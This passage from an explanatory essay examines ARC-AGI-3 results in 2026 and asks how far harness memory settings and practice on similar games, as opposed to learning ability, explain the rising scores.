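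ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player isn't told the rules or the aim and has to work out both by pressing buttons and seeing what happens. ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, counts 135 games, some public and the rest partly or fully private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the designers set the difficulty by testing people, who can solve all of the games, though this doesn't necessarily mean that any one person solved them all.

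ARC Prize also counts the actions a player takes. In a game without instructions, each action gives the player some experience, so the count roughly measures how much experience the player needed. The table shows how scores changed during 2026. The contest result comes from a separate competition, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
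| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 100% |
| December | Contest winner, by Tufa Labs | 72.56% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that it wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand, then used them to plan its moves.

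### Memory and the software around the model

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, although the model is the same. ARC Prize's standard software carries only the model's saved notes from one request to the next. The alternative keeps the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same kind of change tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

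The better model must account for much of the rise in scores, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% even with the standard software, and the best score in the table from the spring is below 1%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in crediting the software (the "harness").

It also seems fair to let the model keep its reasoning, since people remember why they made their last move and would have trouble learning any game if they forgot. How much a model can learn within a game depends on what it can remember, so scores with and without retained reasoning measure two different systems, as do win rates with and without a persona prompt.

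### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to estimating learning capacity among the tests described here that have results for current models. Its games are hidden, the player starts without instructions, and the number of actions it takes shows roughly how much experience it needed. The main objection is that developers can train a model on similar games.

Keeping the games hidden stops a model from memorising their solutions, but not from learning what such games are usually like. Since March 2026, anyone has been able to study the public games and create thousands more. A model trained on those might already expect one object to be a key and another to be a door. It would then need few actions on a hidden game, much as Sanghi and Dowe's program needed only to recognise the type of question. In the toy model, the training would raise *p*, but an observer who saw only the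 low action count might think *r* was high.

The scores don't show how much of this happened. A rise from under 1% to nearly 100% in about half a year could come from better reasoning, better memory, practice on similar games, or all three. People also bring prior knowledge, and someone who has played many puzzle games will probably do better than someone who has played none.

Human designers can supply part of the knowledge too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% on the public games in July 2026. Tycho can have a second program write a working model of the game, which Tycho tests against what has happened so far. Tycho's designers thought of this sensible way to learn an unfamiliar game, and they could look at the public games while designing the system.

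The prior knowledge of the contest-winning systems is easier to investigate. Faisal reports that these systems are open source and run offline, so other researchers can see what the designers built in. Where the training material is also available, researchers could train one copy of a system with the practice puzzles and another without them and compare the two, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with GPT-6 Astra.

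Comparing scores across versions is harder. ARC Prize describes its aim as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as people do. As models improve, it designs new tests that people can still solve and models can't. CAPTCHA designers choose puzzles in much the same way, which makes scores on different CAPTCHAs hard to compare too. Models' low scores on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring didn't mean that they had become worse at learning since ARC-AGI-2. Now that GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the test can't show whether a later model learns better, unless researchers compare the number of actions each model takes.

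As in the toy model, a second measurement would remove much of the uncertainty about prior knowledge. A researcher could invent a new kind of game after a model's training ended, make ten equally hard examples, and have the model play them in a random order, keeping its memory from one to the next. If the model needed 200 actions to finish the first and 40 to finish the tenth, the difference would measure what it had learned from the first nine.
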